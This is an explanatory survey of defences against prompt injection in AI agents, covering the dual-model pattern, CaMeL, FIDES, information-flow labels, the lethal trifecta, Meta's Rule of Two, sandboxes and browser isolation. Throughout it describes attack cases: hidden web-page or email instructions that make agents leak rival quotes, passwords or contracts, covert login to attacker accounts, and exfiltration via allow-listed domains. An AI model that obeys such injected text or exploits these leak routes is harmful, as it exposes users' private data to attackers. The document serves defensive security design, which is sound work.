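Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. If a user asks for a summary of her latest email, the assistant works like this:

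1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it under a name such as VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but the model that can act never reads it. Willison allowed the controller to pass the quarantined model's answer to that model only when the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories, so the attacker can't add words of their own.

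Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. The protection fails if a programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. The quarantined model's output can also trick the user, for example with instructions to paste scrambled private data into a website.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who came from companies and universities including Google, IBM, Invariant Labs and ETH Zurich, placed Willison's idea among six patterns.

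| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. | Any task that isn't on the list or that depends on a result |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. | Changing the plan later. An injection can still alter what goes into a call, such as the text of an email. |
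| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Code or another model combines the answers. | Reasoning across the full documents. A malicious file can still get itself misfiled. |
| Dual model | A privileged model plans, and a quarantined model reads. | Plans that depend on what the text says |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program, which calls tools and quarantined models. | Anything the program didn't foresee. An injection can still alter the content of an email. |
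| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request from the model's input before the model writes its answer. | Details of the request that the answer might have needed |

Context minimisation deals with injections in the user's own message, such as a customer's attempt to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a discount. The other patterns mostly protect against injections in text from other sources. For an assistant that handles email and a calendar, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider planning first, the dual model and writing code. Google DeepMind developed the code-writing pattern into CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

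### How CaMeL handles the supplier's page

CaMeL fixes a weakness in the dual-model pattern that Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, says he had not known about. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and both the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The privileged model must use the quarantined model to find the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the privileged model will send the document there even though it never reads the attacker's text.

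CaMeL has three parts. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, without tools, reads untrusted text when the program calls it, and returns its answer in a format the program specifies. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It records which other values each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against a policy.

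The buyer's request to compare the supplier's page with the quote and reply might become this program:

1. Find the supplier's latest quote in the inbox.
2. Open the supplier's web page.
3. Have the second model compare the two and draft a reply.
4. Look up the supplier's address in the contacts.
5. Send the draft to that address.

The second model reads the hidden instruction at line 3 and may well try to follow it. But it has no tool for opening the contracts folder or sending mail, and no line of the program carries out the instruction. The instruction can't add one, because the planning model finished the program before the page was opened.

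If the address comes from a new supplier's page, the interpreter records it as untrusted, and a policy can require the software to ask the buyer to confirm it.

### When the supplier wrote the instruction

CaMeL can also handle the attack that the checks on recipients failed to stop. The buyer asks whether a rival is cheaper, and the supplier has planted an instruction to list all competing offers in the reply. The second model receives both quotes and the page, follows the instruction, and drafts a reply containing the rival's prices.

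A rule about the data stops it. Write R(x) for the set of people who may read x. Anything made from x and y may be read only by people who could read both, so its readers are R(x) ∩ R(y). An email may go out only if all its recipients belong to the set of readers of its text. In this case:

- Anyone may read the supplier's page.
- The buyer and the supplier may read the supplier's quote.
- The buyer and the rival may read the rival's quote.

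Only the buyer belongs to all three sets, so the interpreter blocks the draft from being sent to the supplier. Rewording the prices doesn't help, because the rule depends on the draft's sources. The same rule would have blocked comparison.pdf, the file the assistant made from a rival's quote.

The rule also blocks a draft that the second model wrote after reading the rival's quote, even if the draft never mentions the quote. A better program would make two separate calls. One would compare everything and show the result only to the buyer, and the other would draft a reply from the supplier's own page and quote. The second call could also check the quote against the buyer's existing contract with this supplier, and the reply could still go out because the supplier may read that contract. This requires a label on each document, since a single label on the whole contracts folder would block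 the reply.

### FIDES and its two kinds of label

Information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and restricts where labelled data can go, is decades older than language models. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. Every piece of data has one label for trust and another for confidentiality. Data derived from several sources is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and, as above, only readers allowed to see all the sources can see it.

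The planning model in FIDES chooses one tool call at a time, as an ordinary agent does, instead of writing a whole program in advance. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES hides that data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool or to a second model that has no tools. The planning model can also open the variable, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label, and the policy may block later actions.

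Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows an action with consequences only if trusted data alone led to it. The second allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. They point out that the second policy doesn't prevent an injection from influencing the agent, but it limits what the injection can leak.

Costa and colleagues note that a policy can require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient while letting the text of a message depend on untrusted content. This suits replies about a web page, but the buyer's firm would also need the rule about readers, because without it the agent could send out the rival's prices.

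FIDES can also take into account how much information an answer can hold. In one example, a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planning model needs only a yes or no on whether there is a request, so the second model returns just that. A hostile email can cause a wrong answer, but a single yes or no can't carry a new instruction. A policy may therefore let the agent act on the answer even though it came from untrusted text.

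### Passing numbers and choices instead of text

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence based entirely on restricting the answers a quarantined model can give. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and may pass only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a developer-written list to the model that acts, never free text. The developer also limits the length of any list of values, because an attacker could otherwise spell out a message in numbers.

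They did not test the method on AgentDojo. They built three agents of their own, each in an ordinary and a protected version:

- **A shopping agent** needs to know what customers think of a product. The quarantined model turns each review into two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The agent uses the median of each, so one hostile review has little effect.
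- **A calendar agent** arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model reads the other person's emails and passes on only suggested times, chosen from a fixed set of slots.
- **A programming agent** repairs software from bug reports. The quarantined model passes on the category of bug, the number of each suspicious file in a list, and line numbers.

| Agent | Model | Utility, ordinary | Utility, protected | Attack success rate, ordinary | Attack success rate, protected |
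|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Programming | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents showed no measurable loss in performance, because a score or a time slot holds nearly everything they need. The programming agent succeeded about a third less often when it could no longer read bug reports, which explain problems in prose. Jacob and colleagues had to test several formats before they found one that worked even this well. A cleverer attack should not change the zero success rates, because none of the permitted types can hold a sentence. Without that restriction, the results would be weak evidence, since each attack used only one fixed text.

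In the buyer's case, the permitted types would cover a price, a delivery time in days and a currency, but not a clause about who pays for late deliveries.

### Security and utility on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, using the AgentDojo attack that worked best against that model. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, after removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged. Against FIDES, 21 injections succeeded with its policies switched off and none with them on.

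The labels in this test were unusually good because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use, so it would have to either mark more fields as untrusted and lose more work, or risk missing one that an attacker uses.

Their results for utility without an attack show what the protection costs.

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
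|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, utility fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES with policies. About 24 of those 34 percentage points were lost before any policy applied, mostly because GPT-4o handled the hidden variables badly. That part of the loss should shrink with better models. Under the same policies, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

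The paper's headline claim that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent is based on running both under the same policies. That comparison is fair for a company that has already decided to enforce those policies, but the first row is also relevant to one that is still deciding.

CaMeL's developers wrote that it effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the benchmark's banking tasks with two newer models. They also tested Randori, their own agent, which tracks labels under rules they had proved correct by machine. Each agent attempted the 16 tasks three times. Some attack runs on CaMeL did not finish, so the totals differ.

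| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

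CaMeL's 37.5% comes from only sixteen tasks, so its margin of error is about 27 points either way. The drop of nearly half when the policies were turned on is still probably real, because it appeared with both models and other groups have found something similar. *SPA* (2026), which also plans before it reads, reports that flow control cut its utility on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0% and the attack success rate from at most 0.4% to zero. A policy stopped about 53% of its trials, typically one that forbade using a tool's untrusted output as input to a more sensitive tool.

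The benchmark makes the policies look less useful than they are. Planning first had already stopped almost every attack, but in 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the plan would never call. A supplier who wants a rival's prices can instead get them through the reply the buyer asked for, which is already in the plan, and only a rule about data stops that.

The results for FIDES and CaMeL don't show which is better, because the models, tasks and policies differ. Randori and CaMeL ran on the same tasks and models, but Garby and colleagues developed Randori, and Randori can relax its rules in a way CaMeL can't.

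### Getting some of the lost work back

Randori's planning model can mark untrusted data in its program as acceptable for a particular use, which security researchers call endorsement. For example, if the user says to pay the bill in a file, the program can endorse the account number from that file. The planning model decides this before it reads the file, so the file's author can't influence the decision. With MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 31 of the 48 tasks with endorsement and 26 without it. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited endorsement in a task that told the agent to pay whatever a file said. The attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

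*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that most evaluations exaggerate the drawbacks of flow control. These evaluations compare a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected one that takes risky actions freely. Real products usually ask the user before such actions. An agent with flow control needs to ask only when an action would break a policy, so it can ask the user less often.

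Prudentia adds two things to FIDES. Prudentia tells the planning model which labels and policies apply, so the model can avoid opening a variable that would block later steps. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user confirms the email once rather than approving ten actions. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions.

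This shortcut relies on the user reading the email properly, because one careless confirmation now authorises all ten actions. The evidence on approval prompts gives little reason to expect people to spot a bad item halfway down a list. Prudentia doesn't offer the same shortcut for confidential data, because whether sharing is acceptable depends on the situation.

Another approach helps the agent find a permitted route after a policy blocks it. *APPA* (2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash on a different benchmark, AgentThreatBench. None of 720 attacks succeeded, and utility was between 64.2% and 76.7%. Control runs with an open policy reached at least 90.0% utility but let at least 30.0% of attacks succeed. So flow control reduces utility for current models too, though these figures can't be compared with those from AgentDojo.

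Some of the loss comes from label creep, in which labels spread too far. If an agent has read one confidential document, everything it writes afterwards may count as confidential, even text unrelated to the document. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this in teams of agents, without using a language model. Routing all messages through one central agent spread labels further than letting agents communicate directly. When 4 of a task's 20 tool calls introduced sensitive data, the central agent added about five percentage points to the share of calls that ended up with a sensitive label. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the spread, but no arrangement prevented it. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

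More precise tracking could also help. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected a tool call and drops the labels of the rest. With an agent running Qwen3-8B on AgentDojo, it removed more label creep than most of the methods it was compared with, and no attack got past a trust-based policy. But because its estimates are statistical, it can drop a label it should have kept, so it doesn't offer the certainty that makes flow control attractive.

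Planning first also takes extra preparation. An ordinary agent can work out the structure of a tool's output after seeing it, but CaMeL has to write code for that output beforehand. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) therefore had to add a full description of the output format to every tool, and reports that CaMeL's original developers did the same. It describes this as a modest, one-time job for the developer of each set of tools. CaMeL was also significantly slower than simple filters in the tests for *ToolFence* (2026), partly because a program is longer than an ordinary tool call.

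### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers which actions happen and where data goes, but not whether the data is true. If the supplier's page lists a false price, the label correctly records the page as the source, but the comparison is still wrong. A hidden instruction can also make the second model describe a poor offer as the cheapest in a summary the buyer may act on, or lead to a reply that accepts a higher price. The rules on who can read the data don't prevent such a reply, because the supplier is allowed to read everything in it. A policy could require every email to contain only trusted text, but that would block any reply based on the page.

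**Tasks whose steps depend on a document.** Like Progent's first set of rules, a plan written beforehand can't cover a request to do whatever an email says. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the right sequence of calls depends on what the tools return. These make up 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks. So the share of tasks that a plan written beforehand can't cover depends heavily on the kind of work an office does.

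A planning model can also undermine the separation by complying too fully with a user's request. When asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, CaMeL's planning model sometimes wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so that it could carry out any instruction the file might contain. With the policies off, this gave the attacker access to the tools again. It accounted for two of the five successful attacks on CaMeL in Garby and colleagues' tests.

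**Policies and labels can be wrong.** CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to specify and maintain security policies. Willison writes that this makes him "deeply nervous", because he still has trouble with such policies after two decades of work on application security. The rule about readers, for instance, protects the rival's quote only if somebody has recorded who may read it. For an email, the sender and recipients are a reasonable guess, but a file copied into a shared folder may have lost that information.

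Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secret data. If a program sends an email only when an account balance is high, the email reveals something about the balance even if its text doesn't mention it. CaMeL blocks this direct case. But a program could change a second value only when the balance is low, then send the email if that value is unchanged. When the balance is high, the change never happens, so CaMeL never marks the second value as secret. An injection on a web page can't write CaMeL's program, so the gap is hard to exploit, but a planning model could accidentally write a program that leaks this way. FIDES deliberately doesn't track this kind of leak, because its developers thought doing so would block too much ordinary work.

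All these designs trust the user's request. If a malicious extension types the request, as in prompt forcing, the planning model will write a program for the attacker. The rule about readers could still stop the contracts from going to a stranger, but it wouldn't stop the extension from making the assistant delete mail. FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy. A poisoned description from an MCP server goes directly to the planning model, so a company that uses these designs still has to vet its connectors.

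**Agents that operate a screen.** These designs work best when tools return structured data. A browser agent usually has to look at a page to learn what it can click, so the page can influence its next action, which the designs are meant to prevent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. The planning model writes the whole program before it sees the screen, with branches for the situations it expects. A second model looks at screenshots and answers the program's questions, such as where a button is or whether a page has finished loading. Further checks stop the program if an answer appears to be the result of an attack.

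The page can't add a new action to such a program, but it can still affect which branch the program takes and which button it clicks, so a renamed button like LayerX's could mislead it. The program also fails on a pop-up or redesigned form that the planning model didn't include in its plan. The buyer's assistant only has to read the supplier's page, so a tool that fetches the page's text and can't click would be enough.

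## Isolating the agent and limiting where data can go

A company can also limit which logins, files and ways of sending data out an agent has at any one time. If no single agent has everything a theft requires, the theft fails even when the injection succeeds. This approach also avoids having to label each document, which CaMeL and FIDES require. However, some tasks seem to need all of that access at once.

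### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because the agent then has no private data to steal, never reads the attacker's instruction, or can't send the data out.

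Routes for sending data out are the hardest part of an attack to remove because there are so many. Any tool that can make a web request can send data in that request, as happened with the image in EchoLeak, and a link that the user clicks can do the same. When researchers reported such attacks on commercial products, the vendors usually blocked the particular route that the attack had used.

One tool can supply all three capabilities. GitHub's MCP server could read private code and public issues, which are reports that anyone can file about a software project. It could also create pull requests, which are proposed changes that outsiders can sometimes see. An email connector that can send messages also has all three, since strangers can write to the inbox that holds the user's private mail. Willison warns that vendors can't protect people who combine tools themselves. An MCP server that is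 harmless alone may supply the capability that a user's other tools lack.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

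If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve what it does. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse injections.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as by deleting a file or placing an order. This makes property C broader than Willison's third capability. An assistant that reads the supplier's page and the buyer's mail, and can delete messages but not send anything, doesn't complete the trifecta. It does break the Rule of Two, and it should, because an injection could make it empty the buyer's inbox.

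In *New prompt injection papers* (November 2025), Willison objected that Meta's diagram marks as safe the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state, although that pair can do harm without any private data. He added that an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

| What the buyer's assistant can do | Lethal trifecta? | Breaks the Rule of Two? | What could still go wrong |
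|---|---|---|---|
| Read the supplier's page and her files, and send mail | Yes | Yes | The contracts go to a stranger |
| Read the page and her files, and delete mail but send nothing | No | Yes | She loses her mail |
| Read the page and send mail, without access to her files or inbox | No | No | The reply accepts a higher price |
| Read her files and send mail, but take in only colleagues' text | No | No | A colleague pastes in a stranger's text |

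Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and doesn't claim that an agent that follows it is safe. The rule doesn't cover less serious results of an injection, such as false statements in an answer, and Meta also mentions users who blindly confirm a warning.

### What the buyer's assistant could give up

The assistant in the running example has all three capabilities on either list.

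**Untrusted content.** The email assistant in Meta's example could process mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. That restriction wouldn't help the buyer, because she wants the assistant to read untrusted content, namely the supplier's page and quote.

To protect her private data, she could paste the quote into a session that can open the supplier's page and write to the supplier, but can't open her inbox or the contracts folder. The reply then can't reveal a contract or a rival's offer. The drawbacks are that she has to find the quote herself, which takes perhaps a minute, and that the assistant can't tell her whether a rival is cheaper.

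The assistant could read everything and draft the reply, but leave the user to send it. It would still do most of the useful work, but the user might overlook a rival supplier's price in the draft, much as the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' test approved attachments they should have refused. The assistant would also have to be prevented from opening web addresses it writes itself, because those can carry data out too. Meta's alternative is to let the agent write only to trusted recipients, which stops data from reaching a stranger but not a trusted supplier who planted the instruction.

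She could also split the comparison and the reply between two sessions, much like the two separate calls in the CaMeL program. The first session can't send or change anything, and the second starts with only the supplier's page and quote. She has to make two requests and retype anything from the comparison that she wants the supplier to know. For a task like hers, this seems the best trade-off because she decides what passes from one session to the other.

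Meta describes a version that needs only one session. The agent starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Anything it read on the internet stays in the conversation after the switch, so the software should also remove its ability to change things, which Meta includes in property C alongside communication.

### How attacks on browsers combine

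In January 2026, Trail of Bits applied similar reasoning to browsers with built-in agents, dividing them into four trust zones: the conversation with the agent, the outside servers that run the model, the websites the user visits (each a separate zone), and the rest of the internet. Each tool moves data between zones, and Trail of Bits named four kinds of movement that can go wrong.

| Name | What moves |
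|---|---|
| INJECTION | An outsider's text enters the conversation |
| CTX_IN | Private data from a website enters the conversation |
| REV_CTX_IN | Data from the conversation changes something on a website or in the browser, such as a login |
| CTX_OUT | Data from the conversation goes out to the internet |

With INJECTION alone, the researchers got an agent to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Adding CTX_OUT let them steal the contents of the conversation. When they also had CTX_IN, they could take data from other sites where the user had logged in. These three together make up the lethal trifecta.

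INJECTION and REV_CTX_IN are a less obvious pair. The researchers had an agent silently log the user in to an attacker-controlled account. The user might then enter confidential information, thinking the account was their own. The agent doesn't have to read or send private data, because the user supplies it later. This supports Willison's objection to the Rule of Two, since the attack needs only untrusted input and the ability to change something.

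Trail of Bits did not name the browsers, because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the flaws are still there. The company recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents, with a list of every source that has entered the conversation:

1. If the list is empty, the agent may make any request.
2. If it holds one source, the agent may make requests only to that source.
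3. If it holds several, the agent may make no requests, because nobody can tell which source influenced the model.

Each file counts as a separate source, and the agent may use web search only while the list is empty.

The buyer's task fails under Trail of Bits' rule because her mailbox and the supplier's page are two sources. The assistant can't send the reply, even though the supplier is entitled to read everything in it. The rule about readers in the previous section would allow the reply, but it requires somebody to record who may read each document. Trail of Bits' rule needs only a list of sources, so it is easier to run, but it blocks more work. The company says the idea needs further research.

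### Browsing without the user's logins

As a short-term measure, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's web tools in a separate browser that has none of the user's cookies, history or stored data. That would have stopped Brave's attack on Comet, because the agent would have reached login pages at Perplexity and Gmail instead of the user's accounts.

Trail of Bits concedes that a browser without logins can't do much of what people want an agent for. Users can log in again inside the isolated browser when a task requires it, but this takes time and puts that account back within an attacker's reach. The lack of logins doesn't affect the buyer if the supplier's prices are public, but if they are behind a customer login, she has to either log in or copy the prices out herself.

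The isolated browser can also leak whatever is in the conversation, because logging out only removes access to private data on websites. If the assistant has read her mail through a connector, an injected instruction can make it put a rival's quote from that mail into a web address and open that address in the browser.

Isolating the machine has a similar gap. According to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, Gemini by default browses and runs code in small virtual machines, or simulated computers, in Google's cloud. This helps protect the user's own computer. But in Google's example, Gemini investigates an electricity bill by reading the user's email and opening their account with the utility, so a hidden instruction could still make it leak private data. Google therefore adds fixed rules outside the model that limit which addresses Gemini may open or send information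 to.

### Sandboxes and approval prompts

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code, where the agent often works by running shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. The operating system itself enforces two limits on them:

- A command can change files only in the project's folder and a few other permitted places.
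- A command can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each address against a list of approved ones.

The network limit and the file limit depend on each other. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out the secret keys that give access to other machines. If only the network were restricted, the agent could alter the system to escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

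The sandbox's limits apply whatever the model does, so Claude Code can run commands inside them without asking the user each time. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced approval prompts by 84%, but the figure comes from its own staff and doesn't measure how well sandboxing prevents attacks. People quickly stop reading approval prompts, so seeing fewer may also lead them to answer more carefully.

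An 84% cut would reduce the buyer's 18 prompts a week to about three, but she is unlikely to see a reduction close to that. A programming agent mostly works on files in one folder, where a sandbox can contain a mistake. Her assistant's riskiest action is sending email, which is useful only if it leaves the sandbox.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and MCP servers on the user's machine run with the user's full access. By default, a sandboxed command can read most of the computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. The network default is much safer because the list of approved addresses starts empty. Companies that want one boundary around everything can run all of Claude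 Code inside a container or virtual machine.

Administrators who want to require the sandbox need to change two more defaults. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it, and if a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. In the mode that bypasses permission checks, the retry runs without user approval.

Keeping passwords and keys outside the sandbox also helps. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the agent has only a limited credential for saving its code. A relay checks the request, for instance that the code is going to the right branch of the project, and then adds the real login. A hijacked agent could still misuse that access during the session, but it couldn't steal the login to use later. A company could protect a mailbox the same way, with a relay that holds the buyer's login and accepts only one message to one address.

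### Chrome's limits on sites

Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on the University of Washington's tests of seven agentic browsers. If ordinary software limited which sites the agent could access, the policy's protection would depend less on the model.

Google announced such a limit for Chrome's agent in December 2025, under the name Agent Origin Sets. An origin is, roughly, a website's address. As Parker describes the design, a gating function that never sees untrusted web content decides which sites are relevant to the user's task. It sorts them into two sets:

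- The agent can only read the sites in one set. If a page contains material from a site outside both sets, such as an advertisement, Chrome doesn't show that material to the model.
- The agent can read the sites in the other set and also click and type on them.

Data from the permitted sites can go only to sites where the agent may act. Before the agent opens a new site, a separate model judges whether the site is relevant. A fixed check also limits any addresses the agent writes itself to known, public ones.

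Summarising a Reddit post doesn't require the agent to open Gmail or an account page, so the gating function should refuse both. That would stop an attack like the one on Comet. The buyer's task is harder to protect this way because her assistant, if it worked in Chrome, would need to read the supplier's site and act on her webmail, and an instruction to include a rival's quote in the reply involves no other site.

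Parker acknowledged that the first version tracked only the set of sites where the agent may both read and act, so a company that relies on the separate read-only set should confirm that its version of Chrome has it. Google presented the design again to business customers in August 2026. According to Cyber Security 360's *Con l’architettura agentica di Chrome Enterprise il browser è un'altra cosa*, the design still limits the agent to sites relevant to the task, and Google still treats indirect injection as unsolved. More people now depend on these limits, as Kanchwala reports in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* that Google has opened the feature to paying subscribers in India.

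A stricter design would give each site its own agent or tool. Trail of Bits suggests one tool per service, such as a dedicated Gmail tool, but notes that a browser might need dozens of them and would work poorly on unfamiliar sites.

Separating agents protects data only if software also limits what they pass to each other. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Hidden text on a web page led the main agent to collect passwords and code and pass them to a second agent, which controlled a browser and sent them to a malicious site.

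Separation by site also fails when one site, such as a mailbox, holds both the attacker's text and the private data. The Trail of Bits researchers stole details from an Instagram account by sending it a direct message, which the agent read when the user asked for a summary.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI took a blunter approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that switches off the features that could carry data out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and the company extended it to personal accounts in June. The setting disables agent mode and Deep Research, stops ChatGPT from downloading files, and stops code that ChatGPT has written from using the network.

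In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored. No request goes to the live site, so an injected instruction can't send data out in a web address. The stored copy can still contain the instruction. OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, says that the setting doesn't keep injections out and that a hidden instruction could still make an answer wrong.

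The buyer might find that a stored page is missing or out of date, which is a serious drawback when she is comparing prices. She would probably also have to send the reply herself. OpenAI doesn't think most users need the setting and recommends it for people who handle sensitive data, such as executives and security teams. Users of personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat, so someone who needs a live price can keep the protection in other chats.

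When an employer manages the accounts, the protection from Lockdown Mode depends heavily on the administrator. It doesn't automatically disable every connected app on these accounts, so data can still leave through a connector that sends mail if the administrator allows it. Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

Disabling features protects data only if it closes every route by which data can leave. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that the security company Check Point found a way for data to leave despite Lockdown Mode. The flaw was in ordinary software, and OpenAI has since patched it, as Anthropic and Google patched theirs. OpenAI warns that connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques may still let data out.

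### When a permitted address can lead anywhere

Several of these designs depend on an allow-list of addresses the agent may contact. Like an allow-list of extensions, it relies on the approved items not changing after approval. It also relies on data sent to an approved address going no further.

The first assumption failed in ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack on Salesforce in which a trusted domain had expired. If the owner of a domain name doesn't renew it, somebody else can register it, and software that checks only the name will still allow the domain. Companies can reduce this risk by removing addresses they no longer use and regularly checking who owns the rest, both of which are easier with a short list.

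The second assumption is wrong for any service that anyone can join. Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak. The proxy checks the domain, but not whose GitHub project receives the data. EchoLeak used a Microsoft Teams service that was on the allow-list, and the Comet attack sent a password through Reddit. Trail of Bits also extracted data from agents that could contact only permitted domains, and even through ordinary web searches.

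Shared documents are a likely problem for the buyer's firm. Suppose her assistant is allowed to write to the firm's document service, where she and the supplier share a document for planning deliveries. An injected instruction could make the assistant copy the contracts into that document. The supplier would later read them there, even though the assistant had contacted only an approved address.

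A list of allowed destinations is safe only if an attacker can't read what the agent writes to any of them.

| Permitted destination | Who could read what the agent writes there |
|---|---|
| The firm's internal archive | Staff with access to it |
| The supplier's website | The supplier |
| A document shared with the supplier | Staff and the supplier |
| A public project on GitHub | Anyone |
| A domain that has expired | Whoever registers it next |

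OpenAI gives administrators much the same advice for Lockdown Mode. It recommends against letting an agent write through an app, even a trusted one, unless administrators can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result. Reading through a trusted app carries less risk of leaking data, though it may give the agent the data that an attacker wants to steal.

The buyer's firm could let the assistant write only to folders that no outsider can open, and prevent it from changing who has access to them. The buyer would then have to update the delivery plan herself. If she wanted the assistant to update it, the assistant could work in a session with access to the plan and the supplier's messages but not the contracts.
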